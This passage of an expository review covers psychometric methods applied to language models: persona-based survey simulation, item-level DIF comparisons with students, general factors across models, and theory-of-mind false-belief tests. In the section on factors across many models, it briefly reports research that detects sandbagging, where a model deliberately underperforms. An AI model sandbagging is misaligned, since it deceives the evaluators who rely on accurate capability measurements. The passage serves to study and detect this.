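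In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, models reproduced the human factor structure much better on some questionnaires than on others. The researchers measured the similarity between human and model factor loadings with Tucker's φ, which is 1 when the patterns are identical. On the engagement questionnaire, φ averaged .86, but it still averaged .76 when they shuffled the item labels so that the loadings no longer belonged to the right items. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance on this questionnaire, and only 16 did better than chance on attitudes to change. On work performance, the models averaged .83 compared with .37 after shuffling, and all 30 models with a usable factor solution did better than chance.

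The two researchers also built a simulator that involves no language, called a *Gaussian copula*. It copies how often people choose each answer and how strongly the items correlate, then generates new respondents. They fitted it to the answers of the other 163 employees and scored every sample from 0 to 1 for overall similarity to the human data. The copula scored .82, the best language model (MiniMax M3) .81, and the real answers of the 100 employees .89.

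The copula had 163 people's answers to the same items, while MiniMax M3 had only a profile. By this measure, what the model had learned about employees in general was about as useful as 163 completed questionnaires. Memorized wording doesn't explain its score, since no model could recall more than 4.7% of the Lithuanian items, though the models may have read about the questionnaires in English. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider the result poor for language models, and it does count against using them to replace survey respondents.

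*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an October follow-up, compared 47 text-generating models with corrected scoring of reverse-keyed items. The correction changed the order of the models but not the main conclusion. In the typical model, the average correlation between items was .36, compared with .22 in people, and a single dimension accounted for 49% of the variance, compared with 28% in people. The 11 models released since the first audit did no better than the older ones, with a median similarity of .64 against .70, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score of all, at .51.

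However, the similarity score is too imprecise to distinguish the best models from people. When the researchers used the 100 employees as the standard, other groups of 100 real employees scored .79 on average and the best model scored .84.

The follow-up also included 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. Most had average correlations closer to the human level, but they separated the subscales less well than people did. Their answers mainly followed one general dimension, as if each profile made a person more or less positive about everything.

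Part of the problem is that the profiles barely help to predict answers. A regression that used each employee's profile was only 1.0% better than giving every employee the same forecast, based on how often other employees chose each option. People with the same age, role and sector still answer very differently, for reasons the profile leaves out, so a model that gives its best guess for each profile will produce answers that vary too little.

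### Exaggerated links between traits

Hsu and colleagues gave models more relevant information. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which have 16 subscales on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and the Big Five. For each questionnaire, a model received one student's answers and filled in the other six questionnaires as that student. The 14 models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with up to 14 billion parameters.

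Larger models came closer to the human pattern of correlations between subscales, but they also exaggerated it. The researchers measured the exaggeration with a regression slope. At a slope of 1.5, two correlations that differ by .20 in people differ by .30 in the model. The slopes ranged from about .5 in the smallest models to 1.53 in the largest.

The exaggeration could have a harmless explanation. People answer with some random error, which weakens the correlations between their scores, and a model that answers more cleanly would show stronger ones. Psychologists can estimate the correlation without this error by

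corrected *r* = *r* / √(alpha₁ × alpha₂),

where the alphas belong to the two scales. If both are .80, an observed correlation of .40 becomes .50. After this correction, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still between 1.19 and 1.39, so random error explains only part of the exaggeration. Hsu and colleagues note that an earlier study, which always started from Big Five answers, found slopes near 1 after correction.

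They also looked for the same structure inside the models. For each subscale, they compared a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) when the prompt contained the highest possible answers with its activations when the prompt contained the lowest. The difference gives a direction in activation space. If the subscales are related in the model as they are in people's answers, subscales that correlate in people should have similar directions. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with instruction training, the similarities between directions correlated at .66 with the human correlations. Similar item wording explained almost none of this match. In models without instruction training, the correlation was never above .14.

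In an abstract for a 2026 conference, Hsu and colleagues concluded that models "encode structured representations aligned with psychological constructs", but in the full text, from November, they say they have not shown that these directions produce the answers. Their own results give reason to doubt it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without instruction training also exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, although its directions hardly matched the human pattern. When they added directions to a model's activations to see whether its answers would change accordingly, the results depended on how they had calculated the directions.

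### Knowing about traits and having them

Most of these analyses keep the model fixed and vary the persona. In a simple form, each answer to an item is then

answer = model's own tendency + effect of the persona + error.

The model's own tendency is the same for every persona, so it adds the same amount to everyone's answer to a given item. This doesn't change the correlations between items, so it doesn't change alpha or the factor loadings either. The correlations therefore describe only the characters the model plays, not any trait the model itself has.

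Those correlations show that a model has captured, at least roughly, how traits go together in people. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, suggest that this could come from training texts, which carry traces of the personalities and values of the many people who wrote them. They say that models acquire psychological traits from these texts, but add "metaphorically speaking". A psychologist who filled in questionnaires for strangers from a few facts about each might also exaggerate the links between traits, because she would rely on her general picture of people. The copula has no attitudes to organizational change, yet it also reproduced much of the human structure.

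Researchers could look for a model's own traits by giving many models the same personas and comparing their average answers. A model that makes every character more agreeable than other models do may be adding some of its own agreeableness. Petrov and colleagues found a possible sign of this, since both GPT models were more accurate for people who were agreeable, conscientious and extraverted. But a model could also make characters more agreeable because it overestimates how many people are pleasant, so researchers would need to check whether it is unusually agreeable without a persona.

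They would also need a factor structure found across models instead of across personas. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) looks for one using 240 items written for language models. Five factors reappeared when the researchers split the data in half, and mostly remained when they left out any one developer's models. But the overall fit was poor (CFI = .646), and 25 models are very few for so many items.

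Even a clear structure across models could reflect differences in how they learned to describe themselves. Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the supposed trait inside a model, for example by adding one of Hsu and colleagues' directions while the model has no persona. If the direction corresponds to a trait of the model, both its questionnaire answers and its behavior in unrelated tasks should change in the expected way. If only the answers change, the direction may represent only what the model knows about people.

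## Ability tests compared item by item and factor by factor

Ability tests avoid some of the trouble with questionnaires, because a chemistry question has a right answer whether or not the respondent has feelings or a social life. But two respondents can earn the same total by answering different questions correctly. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave the same 22-question chemistry test to high-school students and chatbots. The students averaged 71% correct and the chatbots 76%, but the questions that were hard for students were not, on the whole, the ones that were hard for chatbots. The two groups' success rates on each question correlate at −.07. With so few questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.48 to .36, but even .36 would be low for two groups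 with similar totals.

### Comparing respondents with the same overall score

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people and models of the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly:

P(correct | ability, person) ≠ P(correct | ability, model).

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item. A difference in raw success rates doesn't establish DIF, because a stronger group will do better on nearly every question. Test developers use DIF analysis mainly to find unfair questions. For example, a mathematics problem with difficult wording may put second-language speakers at a disadvantage against classmates who are equally good at mathematics.

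Nobody can observe ability directly, so Zeinfeld and colleagues estimated it with the *rest score*, the number of other questions a respondent answered correctly. For item 6, that is the score on the remaining 21 questions, so the answer to item 6 doesn't affect the estimate.

The older of their two procedures, Mantel-Haenszel, sorts respondents into bands by rest score and compares people with chatbots inside each band. In band *k*, let *A* be the number of people who answered correctly and *B* the number who didn't, *C* and *D* the same counts for chatbots, and *N* the total. The procedure combines the bands into one odds ratio:

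α = Σ(*A*ₖ*D*ₖ / *N*ₖ) / Σ(*B*ₖ*C*ₖ / *N*ₖ).

If α is 1, people and chatbots in the same band have the same odds of success. If α is 2, a person's odds are twice a chatbot's, and if α is 0.5, they are half. Zeinfeld and colleagues followed guidelines from the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer. They treated a ratio below 1.5 in either direction as negligible, one between 1.5 and 2 as moderate, and one above 2 as large. They flagged an item if the difference was at least moderate and statistically significant (p < .05).

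Logistic regression uses the rest score itself instead of bands:

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*G* + β₃(*R* × *G*).

*R* is the rest score, and *G* is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. At a given rest score, the gap between chatbots and people is β₂ + β₃*R*. If β₃ is zero, the gap is the same at every level of ability, which psychometricians call *uniform* DIF. Otherwise the gap grows, shrinks or changes direction as ability rises, and the DIF is *non-uniform*.

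Significance alone means little in a large sample, so Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged an item only if adding the two group terms, β₂ and β₃, also raised McFadden's R² by at least .035. This measure of fit is 1 − ℓ(model) / ℓ(null), where ℓ is the log-likelihood and the null model gives every respondent the same chance of success.

### Questions that favored students or chatbots

The chemistry test was practice for a school-leaving exam, and 931 students had taken it. Zeinfeld and colleagues also used the quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with 40 questions and more than 4,800 examinees. They tested six chatbots, an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5. They gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF 20 times, in separate sessions, and it returned a list of final answers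 each time.

Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. Two chemistry specialists, one of whom leads the team that analyzes the national exam every year, then tried to explain why the chemistry questions were flagged. The table shows the eight questions they discussed.

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Favored by logistic regression | Favored by Mantel-Haenszel | What the question demands, according to the experts |
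|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | .563 | .865 | Chatbots | Students | Resisting the common belief that table salt is made of atoms |
| 16 | .429 | .917 | Chatbots | Students | Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps |
| 17 | .484 | .979 | Chatbots | Students | Applying conservation of matter to the whole experiment |
| 19 | .374 | .802 | Chatbots | Students | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
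| 6 | .918 | .479 | Students | Chatbots | Reading incomplete diagrams and labels for solutions |
| 7 | .968 | .667 | Students | Chatbots | Reading incomplete diagrams and labels for solutions |
| 14 | .827 | .458 | Students | Chatbots | Careful reading and a calculation in several stages |
| 15 | .783 | .365 | Students | Chatbots | Careful reading and a calculation in several stages |

Item 14 gives the volume of one mole of gas, and the respondent has to notice that this applies to the gases in the reaction but not to the liquids. Item 15 mentions that the volumes were measured under the same conditions, which is a hint that the volumes are proportional to the number of moles. The experts concluded that chatbots do well when a formal rule determines the answer, while students still do better with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

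Results from another exam support the explanation about diagrams. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested 12 configurations of four recent models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Even when the models received the images, their odds of answering a question with images correctly were about a third of their odds on other questions. Without the images, the odds fell to about a ninth.

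The explanation about long calculations is weaker. Item 16 also takes several steps, and chatbots did far better on it than students. The experts knew which group each item favored before they explained why, and they didn't look at unflagged items, which may make the same demands. Items 14 and 15 also aren't separate evidence, since the experts noted that a mistake in one can carry over into the other. The chatbots' instructions may have mattered too, because a request for a list of final answers leaves little room to write out a calculation. This probably hurt the older models most.

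### Opposite results from the two procedures

Mantel-Haenszel flagged many more questions than logistic regression did, with 17 of the 22 in chemistry and 29 of the 40 on the entrance exam. These include all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but the two procedures give opposite directions for every one of them.

Item 6 shows which verdict to believe, because students did far better on it than chatbots, yet Zeinfeld and colleagues' Mantel-Haenszel table lists it as a chatbot advantage. Before matching on ability, the students' odds of success were .918 / .082 = 11.2 and the chatbots' were .479 / .521 = 0.92. The students' odds were about 12 times higher, far above the cut-off for a large difference. Matching could reverse this if the chatbots were much weaker on the rest of the test, but they were slightly stronger, averaging 16.3 correct answers on the other 21 questions against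 the students' 14.8. Matching therefore compares them with better-than-average students, which should widen the gap.

The rest of the chemistry table has the same problem. Students had the higher success rate on all eight questions it lists as favoring chatbots, and chatbots had the higher rate on all nine it lists as favoring students. If the procedure were merely unreliable, it would have got some of the directions right. The rule that Zeinfeld and colleagues give for reading α is correct when people are the reference group, so someone probably entered the two groups the wrong way round.

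The experts worked from the logistic regression table, so they explained the right directions. But Zeinfeld and colleagues also say that Mantel-Haenszel found a chatbot advantage on items 6 and 7, although students had scored higher on both. This reversal is probably a coding error rather than an advantage that matching revealed. Zeinfeld and colleagues haven't published success rates for the entrance exam's questions, so nobody can check the directions for that exam in the same way.

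Because the procedures disagreed, Zeinfeld and colleagues ran a placebo test to find out which to trust. Fifty times for each test, they replaced the chatbots with a random sample of 60 students or examinees and repeated the analysis. Any item flagged in these runs is a false alarm, because both groups come from the same population. Mantel-Haenszel flagged many different items once or twice, so they concluded that it is too noisy to use alone.

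The counts don't support such a harsh verdict on Mantel-Haenszel. It raised 67 false alarms in 2,000 chances on the entrance exam (3.4%) and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry test (2.5%). A procedure with a 5% significance threshold should produce about this many, or slightly more. Logistic regression did clearly better on the entrance exam, with no false alarms, but worse on the chemistry test, with between 31 and 40.

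Most of the chemistry false alarms came from items 5, 9 and 10. Zeinfeld and colleagues found that success on these items hardly correlated with the rest score (.04 to .11), and they recommend using logistic regression only on items where this correlation is at least .20. Items 5 to 10 were also very easy, with more than 90% of students answering them correctly, and logistic regression flagged only these six more than once in the placebo runs. When nearly everyone answers correctly, a few wrong answers in a group of 60 can look like a large difference.

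### Six chatbots counted as 120 respondents

Both procedures assume that every respondent is independent of the others. Twenty runs of GPT-4o are much more alike than 20 students, so they contain much less information. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent respondents that a clustered sample is worth by

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of respondents, *m* the number in each cluster, and *ρ* the correlation between two members of the same cluster. If two runs of the same chatbot correlate at .8 on an item, the 120 runs are worth 120 / (1 + 19 × .8), or about seven respondents.

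On item 6, the chatbots' success rate was 48%, roughly what we'd see if three of them nearly always answered correctly and three nearly always failed. The chance that three or more of six randomly chosen students would fail this item is only about 1%. So item 6 would look unusual even with six respondents, but many smaller differences would no longer be significant.

The placebo test can't detect this problem, because the students who stood in for chatbots were all different people. A better control would use six students' answer sheets, each copied 20 times with a few random changes. If the procedures then flagged many items, repeated runs alone could explain much of the original result.

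The chatbots included older models, whose scores formed a lower cluster, and newer models, whose scores formed a higher one. A gap that changes with ability may therefore reflect a difference between model generations. Logistic regression classified half of its 20 flagged items as non-uniform, meaning that the gap changes with ability, and for these items it is hard to distinguish an effect of ability from one of model generation. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked their method on the older models alone, which addresses part of this concern.

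### Too few people at the models' level

Matching also requires people who score as high as the models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees* reviews the evidence that such people are becoming scarce.

According to a 2026 review, Srivatsa and colleagues found that strong general-purpose models scored between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American students on national mathematics and reading tests. Asking a model to play a weaker student rarely makes it perform like one, and OpenAI's o1 answered 99% of questions correctly whichever student it was playing.

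On the Spanish exams, the models scored so close to the ceiling that little remained to compare. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly, and all 12 configurations were right on the same 668 of the 828 questions for which García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón had complete human data. The models' answers therefore can't be used to tell which of those 668 questions are harder.

Both procedures can even miss a large difference when the chatbots make no mistakes on an item. Every chatbot run but only 55% of students answered item 20 of the chemistry test correctly, one of the widest gaps on the test, yet neither procedure flagged it. With no wrong answers among the chatbots, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is zero or infinite and has no usable logarithm, so the software may have dropped the item. Zeinfeld and colleagues don't explain the omission.

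The researchers acknowledge that the newer models may owe some of their high scores to questions they saw during training. Such a leak would distort the results for other questions too. If a model has seen half of a test, its rest score is too high for its real ability, so the procedures match it with stronger students, and it seems to do unusually badly on the questions it hasn't seen. An analyst could mistake these for questions that are especially difficult for chatbots. Leaks are a less likely explanation for the results in Spain, because candidates sat those exams in January 2026, after the models were released.

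### Matching on a score that may not be comparable

Even with enough respondents and no leaked items, DIF analysis is partly circular. It uses the rest of the test to decide whether a person and a chatbot are equally able, which already assumes that the test measures the same ability in both.

In an invented example, a test has ten questions in plain text and ten with diagrams. A typical student answers seven of each kind correctly, while a chatbot answers all ten text questions and four of the diagram questions correctly. Both score 14, so the procedures treat them as equally able and flag the text questions as favoring chatbots and the diagram questions as favoring students. If researchers matched respondents on the text questions alone, only the diagram questions would appear to favor one group, and if they matched on the diagram questions alone, only the text questions would. As with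 partial invariance, researchers can't tell from the answers alone which set of questions is fair.

Researchers usually deal with this by removing the flagged items from the matching score and rerunning the analysis. That works well when only a few of the items are faulty. In the chemistry test, Mantel-Haenszel left only five items unflagged, and one of them was item 20. A score based on those five would be a poor measure of anyone's knowledge of chemistry.

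Zeinfeld and colleagues recognize that their results may reflect several abilities instead of one. If so, an item that "favors chatbots" is one on which chatbots do better than their performance on this particular mix of questions would predict. The same text question would favor them even more on a test with more diagrams.

### Improbable answer sheets

Psychometricians can also examine one respondent at a time. They usually start from *item response theory* (IRT), which gives the probability of a correct answer as a function of the respondent's ability θ and the item's difficulty *b*:

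P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

When a respondent's ability equals a question's difficulty *b*, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The question's *discrimination* *a* determines how steeply that probability rises with ability. After estimating *a* and *b* from people's answers, researchers can calculate how probable a respondent's full set of answers is for someone with the same total score. *Person-fit statistics* summarize the result. A respondent who misses several easy questions and solves several hard ones fits badly, even if the total is ordinary.

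In the chemistry results, for example, item 6 was easy for students and item 20 was much harder. Every chatbot run solved item 20, but 52% of the runs failed item 6. At most 8% of students can have solved item 20 and failed item 6, because only 8% got item 6 wrong.

Strugatski and Alexandron, two of Zeinfeld's co-authors, had already used item response theory in 2025 to distinguish chatbots' answers to multiple-choice tests from people's. They wanted to detect students who cheat with a chatbot, and an improbable pattern of answers is enough for that. Such a pattern is also useful evidence about measurement, because it doesn't depend on treating repeated runs as a population. But a bad fit has many possible causes, including leaked questions and unreadable images, and person-fit statistics alone can't show which one is responsible.

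### Do models find the same questions difficult?

If a model were just a very strong candidate on the human scale, it should make most of its mistakes on the questions that people find hardest. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees*, models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. They are worse at reproducing the actual level of difficulty. Brant and colleagues found that ten models systematically underestimated how difficult students found the questions on a 1,031-question national exam in Brazil.

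On the Spanish exams, the share of people who answered a question correctly correlated at .40 with the share of model configurations that did. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because ceiling effects lower correlations. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, its results show little about which questions are harder, even if it performs exactly like an excellent human candidate.

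García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón therefore simulated what would happen if models and people differed only in their level on a single scale, with the models having the same advantage on every question. The simulation predicted a correlation of .63 (range .59 to .66). The observed correlation of .40 was clearly lower, so the ceiling explains only part of the mismatch. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the 12 configurations, each run once, came from only four models and two companies. Still, the simulation is a much better test than comparing totals because it checks whether the same scale could have produced both sets of answers.

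The two researchers also tested whether surface clues could explain the models' success. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, and a program that used several such clues scored 34.4%. The models scored 90% or more, so clues of this kind can't account for their results. The models evidently have a great deal of relevant knowledge. It is less certain whether that knowledge is organized like a human candidate's, because the questions models get wrong are partly different from the ones candidates get wrong.

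### Factors across many models

Researchers have also looked for shared abilities behind scores on different tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A factor analysis of their scores therefore usually produces a *general factor*, on which all the tests load. Psychologists often call it *g* or general intelligence, though they disagree about what causes it.

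Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, looked for common factors in the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks and found that a small number of factors captured most of the structure. *IQ Test for LLMs* (2025) uses the same approach, treating each benchmark as an item and each model as a test-taker. This design avoids the problem of repeated runs, but 60 models is a small sample for 44 benchmarks.

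The factors may also depend on how researchers assemble the data. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzes models' answers to individual questions and reports three factors, called quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. The highest-ranked questions for these factors came from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HellaSwag (sensible continuations of everyday scenes) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions).

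The labels are plausible, but questions from one benchmark also share a format and a scoring method, and they probably leaked into training data together or not at all. Each of these could make the answers correlate. We would have stronger evidence of a quantitative ability if mathematics questions from several unrelated benchmarks loaded on the same factor. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by Ai2, a research institute that develops open models, is meant for checks of this kind. It audits benchmarks question by question to find out which capabilities they measure.

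Factors found in models can be useful without any human counterpart. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the language models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they deal with harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The researchers could also detect simple forms of *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately underperforms. Refusal strictness doesn't have to be a human trait for this work, because the language models are compared only with each other.

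### A general factor that reflects scale

If a factor analysis of many models finds a single factor behind most of their differences, that factor may be the amount of computation used in training, as Sühr and colleagues pointed out for benchmarks, or more broadly *scale*, which also includes model size and the amount of training data. Scale varies enormously between models and improves performance on almost every benchmark.

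A short calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Imagine ten benchmarks that each correlate at .85 with scale and have nothing else in common. Any two of them will correlate at .85 × .85 = .72. The first principal component will then account for

(1 + 9 × .72) / 10 ≈ 75%

of the variance. Among models of the same scale, the ten benchmarks would be completely uncorrelated. An analyst who ignored scale would find an impressive general factor, and one who compared only models of the same scale would find nothing.

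Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged 4 to 16 without recording their ages, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size would all correlate. This is one reason intelligence tests have separate norms for each age. The general factor in human intelligence research mainly concerns differences between people of the same age.

A factor that reflects scale can still capture real differences in ability. Older children reason better than younger ones, and larger models may likewise acquire broadly useful abilities that smaller ones lack. But scores would rise with scale whether one ability were growing or many separate skills were growing at once.

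*Quantifying construct validity* (2026) proposes a *structured capabilities* model to separate scale from ability. In simplified form, it has two steps:

capability = effect of scale + the model's own deviation

benchmark result = loading × capability + measurement error.

An ordinary factor model contains only the second step, so scale can become the main factor. A *scaling law*, which predicts performance from size or computation, accounts for scale but doesn't by itself separate a capability from the errors in a benchmark. The combined model explained and predicted results better than either method alone. It also lets researchers ask whether a model is better at mathematics than others of its scale and, if so, whether it is better at anything else.

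If a general factor remained after this correction, it would not necessarily be the same as human general intelligence. Two models of equal scale can differ in the quality of their training data or in how long their developers trained them to solve problems step by step. Either difference could make one model score higher on many tests at once. The causes of differences between people, such as genes, schooling and health, have no close equivalent in language models.

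Developers can also change the correlations. A company that trains a small model mostly on mathematics can produce one that scores well in algebra and poorly in history. If many companies did this, the correlation between the two subjects across models would weaken, and so would the general factor. The percentage of variance that the factor explains therefore depends on which models researchers tested, and may change as training methods do.

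Researchers would at least have to show scalar invariance between people and models before treating their general factors as the same. None of these factor studies could test for it because none included people. The item-level results give reason to doubt that it would hold. In the simplest version of item response theory, where all questions discriminate equally well, questions have the same order of difficulty for two groups on the same scale, however far apart the groups' abilities are. On the chemistry test, the order of difficulty was very different for students and chatbots, even though their average scores were almost the same.

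## False-belief tests under controlled changes

Different questions were hard for students and chatbots, but comparing their answers gave only rough clues about why. Researchers can learn more about how a respondent reaches an answer by changing one detail of an item and checking whether the answer changes as it should. They have often done this with false-belief stories, like the one in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it.

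### What the task shows in children

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes the change that false-belief tasks detect in children at about age four as a major developmental shift. Sally's story is an *unexpected transfer* task. In an *unexpected contents* task, a child discovers that a crayon box contains sweets and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

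In 2000, Paul Bloom and Tim German gave two reasons to abandon the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind. First, passing it takes more than theory of mind. A child also has to follow the story, remember both locations and avoid answering with the object's real location. Younger children show some of the ability on versions that make fewer of these demands. Second, a child can have a theory of mind without being able to reason about false beliefs. Long before the age of four, children keep track of what others can see and what they are trying to do. Beliefs are one of seven areas in the classification that Sarıtaş and colleagues use, alongside desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge, perception and non-literal communication.

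These doubts mostly concern children who fail. In 2020, François Quesque and Yves Rossetti asked what passing shows, and proposed two criteria for the tests. The character's mental state must differ from the respondent's own, and no simpler process should be enough to get the answer right. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) discusses these criteria in connection with language models. If Sally watches Anne move the marble, the story fails the first criterion, because a respondent can just say where the marble is. The second is harder to meet, because a respondent who always names the place where the object started would pass every standard false-belief story without considering anyone's beliefs.

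Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) note in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* that even in people, the false-belief task has shown limited agreement with related measures and limited power to predict other outcomes. The human research therefore does little to validate a model's score.

### Kosinski's controls and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski released the first version of his study in February 2023 and later added true-belief controls, which lowered the models' scores. In the final version, he used 20 stories for each type of false-belief task, written by a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the controls, Sam looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains, so she should believe that it contains popcorn.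 ChatGPT-4 gave this answer 88.5%, 99.7% and 99.6% of the time, respectively.

A model that just repeated the label would fail two of these controls and therefore the whole task. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and ChatGPT-4 solved 75%.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman took the stories from Kosinski's first version and altered them in ways that shouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. He tested GPT-3.5, the best model in that version. His best-known alteration, slightly reworded, reads:

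> A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. It is made of clear plastic, so the contents are visible, but the label says "chocolate" instead of "popcorn". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label.

GPT-3.5 then had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%, compared with 99% for the original, opaque bag. Ullman made seven other alterations, four of them to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and John returns.

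| Story | Alteration | Probability of the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Bag | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Bag | A friend has told Sam what is inside, and she believes it | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
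| Cat | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Some of these results are less clear than they appear in the table. When the sentence about the transparent bag was "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favored popcorn by 58% to 36%. In an earlier version of the paper, an accidental extra space in the story reversed that preference. The story about the phone call still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a careful reader might find contradictory.

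Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. A machine that answers a hundred easy multiplication problems but fails at 213 × 261 may have memorized the easy answers, so we shouldn't conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested similar alterations on a larger scale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the questions about transparent containers correctly. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so something was leading the models to the wrong one. ChatGPT also solved a false-belief story about a ring but failed a simpler version in which nobody leaves the room. We would expect this mistake if the model had learned how such stories usually end.

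### When a failure counts as evidence

Failure on a trivial change suggests that a model reached its earlier answers by another route, but only if people given the same change succeed. We can express the strength of this evidence as a ratio:

P(failure | another route) / P(failure | belief tracking).

People's failure rate on an altered story is a rough estimate of how often a model would fail it if the model reasoned as people do. Suppose a respondent who relies on the usual ending would fail the story 95% of the time. If 5% of people also fail it, failure is 19 times as likely for that respondent as for a person, so a model's failure is strong evidence that it reasons differently from people. If half of people fail it, failure is only 1.9 times as likely, and the evidence is much weaker.

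Ullman did not test people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) did, in a control study reported in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and their 757 participants failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did badly, as in Ullman's study, and did significantly worse than people overall. A model's failure on an alteration that people also fail is weak evidence of a difference between models and people, but failures on the other alterations remain informative.

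In their main study, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on five theory-of-mind tests, giving each model each test in 15 separate chats. On standard false-belief stories, people and models scored nearly perfectly. They did almost as well on newly written stories, where only five of 51 people made an error. Memorized wording therefore can't be the main explanation for the models' scores, but the new stories followed the same plot, which the models may have memorized.

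### Belief tracking or common sense?

A model could track beliefs and still fail the transparent-bag story for another reason, such as not inferring that people can see what is inside the bag. People's failure rate would then underestimate how often a model that tracks beliefs fails. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by spelling out one missing inference at a time. They used 14 stories about transparent containers and sampled 20 answers to each version.

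| What the story spells out | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | – | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |

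GPT-4's score rose from 20% to 90% when the story mentioned that the character recognized the contents. The last two rows control for the story's extra length and for the mention of a mental state, and neither explains the whole improvement. A model that only copied the label would have failed in every row, so Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, but less than people do.

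Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the bag made no difference. This counts against Keller and Eisenmann's interpretation of these results, which is that the problem lies in the models' knowledge of the world, since a model has never seen a transparent bag. GPT-4 failed to infer that a character who looks at something knows what it is, and the classification that Sarıtaş and colleagues use counts understanding how perception leads to knowledge as part of theory of mind. The successful version also gave the model much of the answer, because a character who recognizes popcorn obviously believes that it is popcorn. Pi and colleagues therefore located the failure more precisely but did not show that it lay outside theory of mind.

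The wording of a story can also mislead readers because they generally assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If Sam can see the popcorn, the writer has little reason to mention that she reads the label unless the label will affect what she believes. A child who watches puppets act out the scene doesn't get this hint.

### Matching answers and matching computation

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the disagreement to two different questions. A person who observes someone's action *A* infers a mental state *M* through some computation *f*, while a model given the same action infers *M′* through *f′*. We can ask whether the answers match (*M* = *M′*) or whether the computations do (*f* = *f′*). Matching computations would produce the same answers to every story, but the same answers to any number of stories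 wouldn't prove that the computations match.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and, if it recognizes itself, touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but passing wouldn't make it self-aware or make the test useless for animals. Ullman had used similar reasoning to reject the claim that either models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people.

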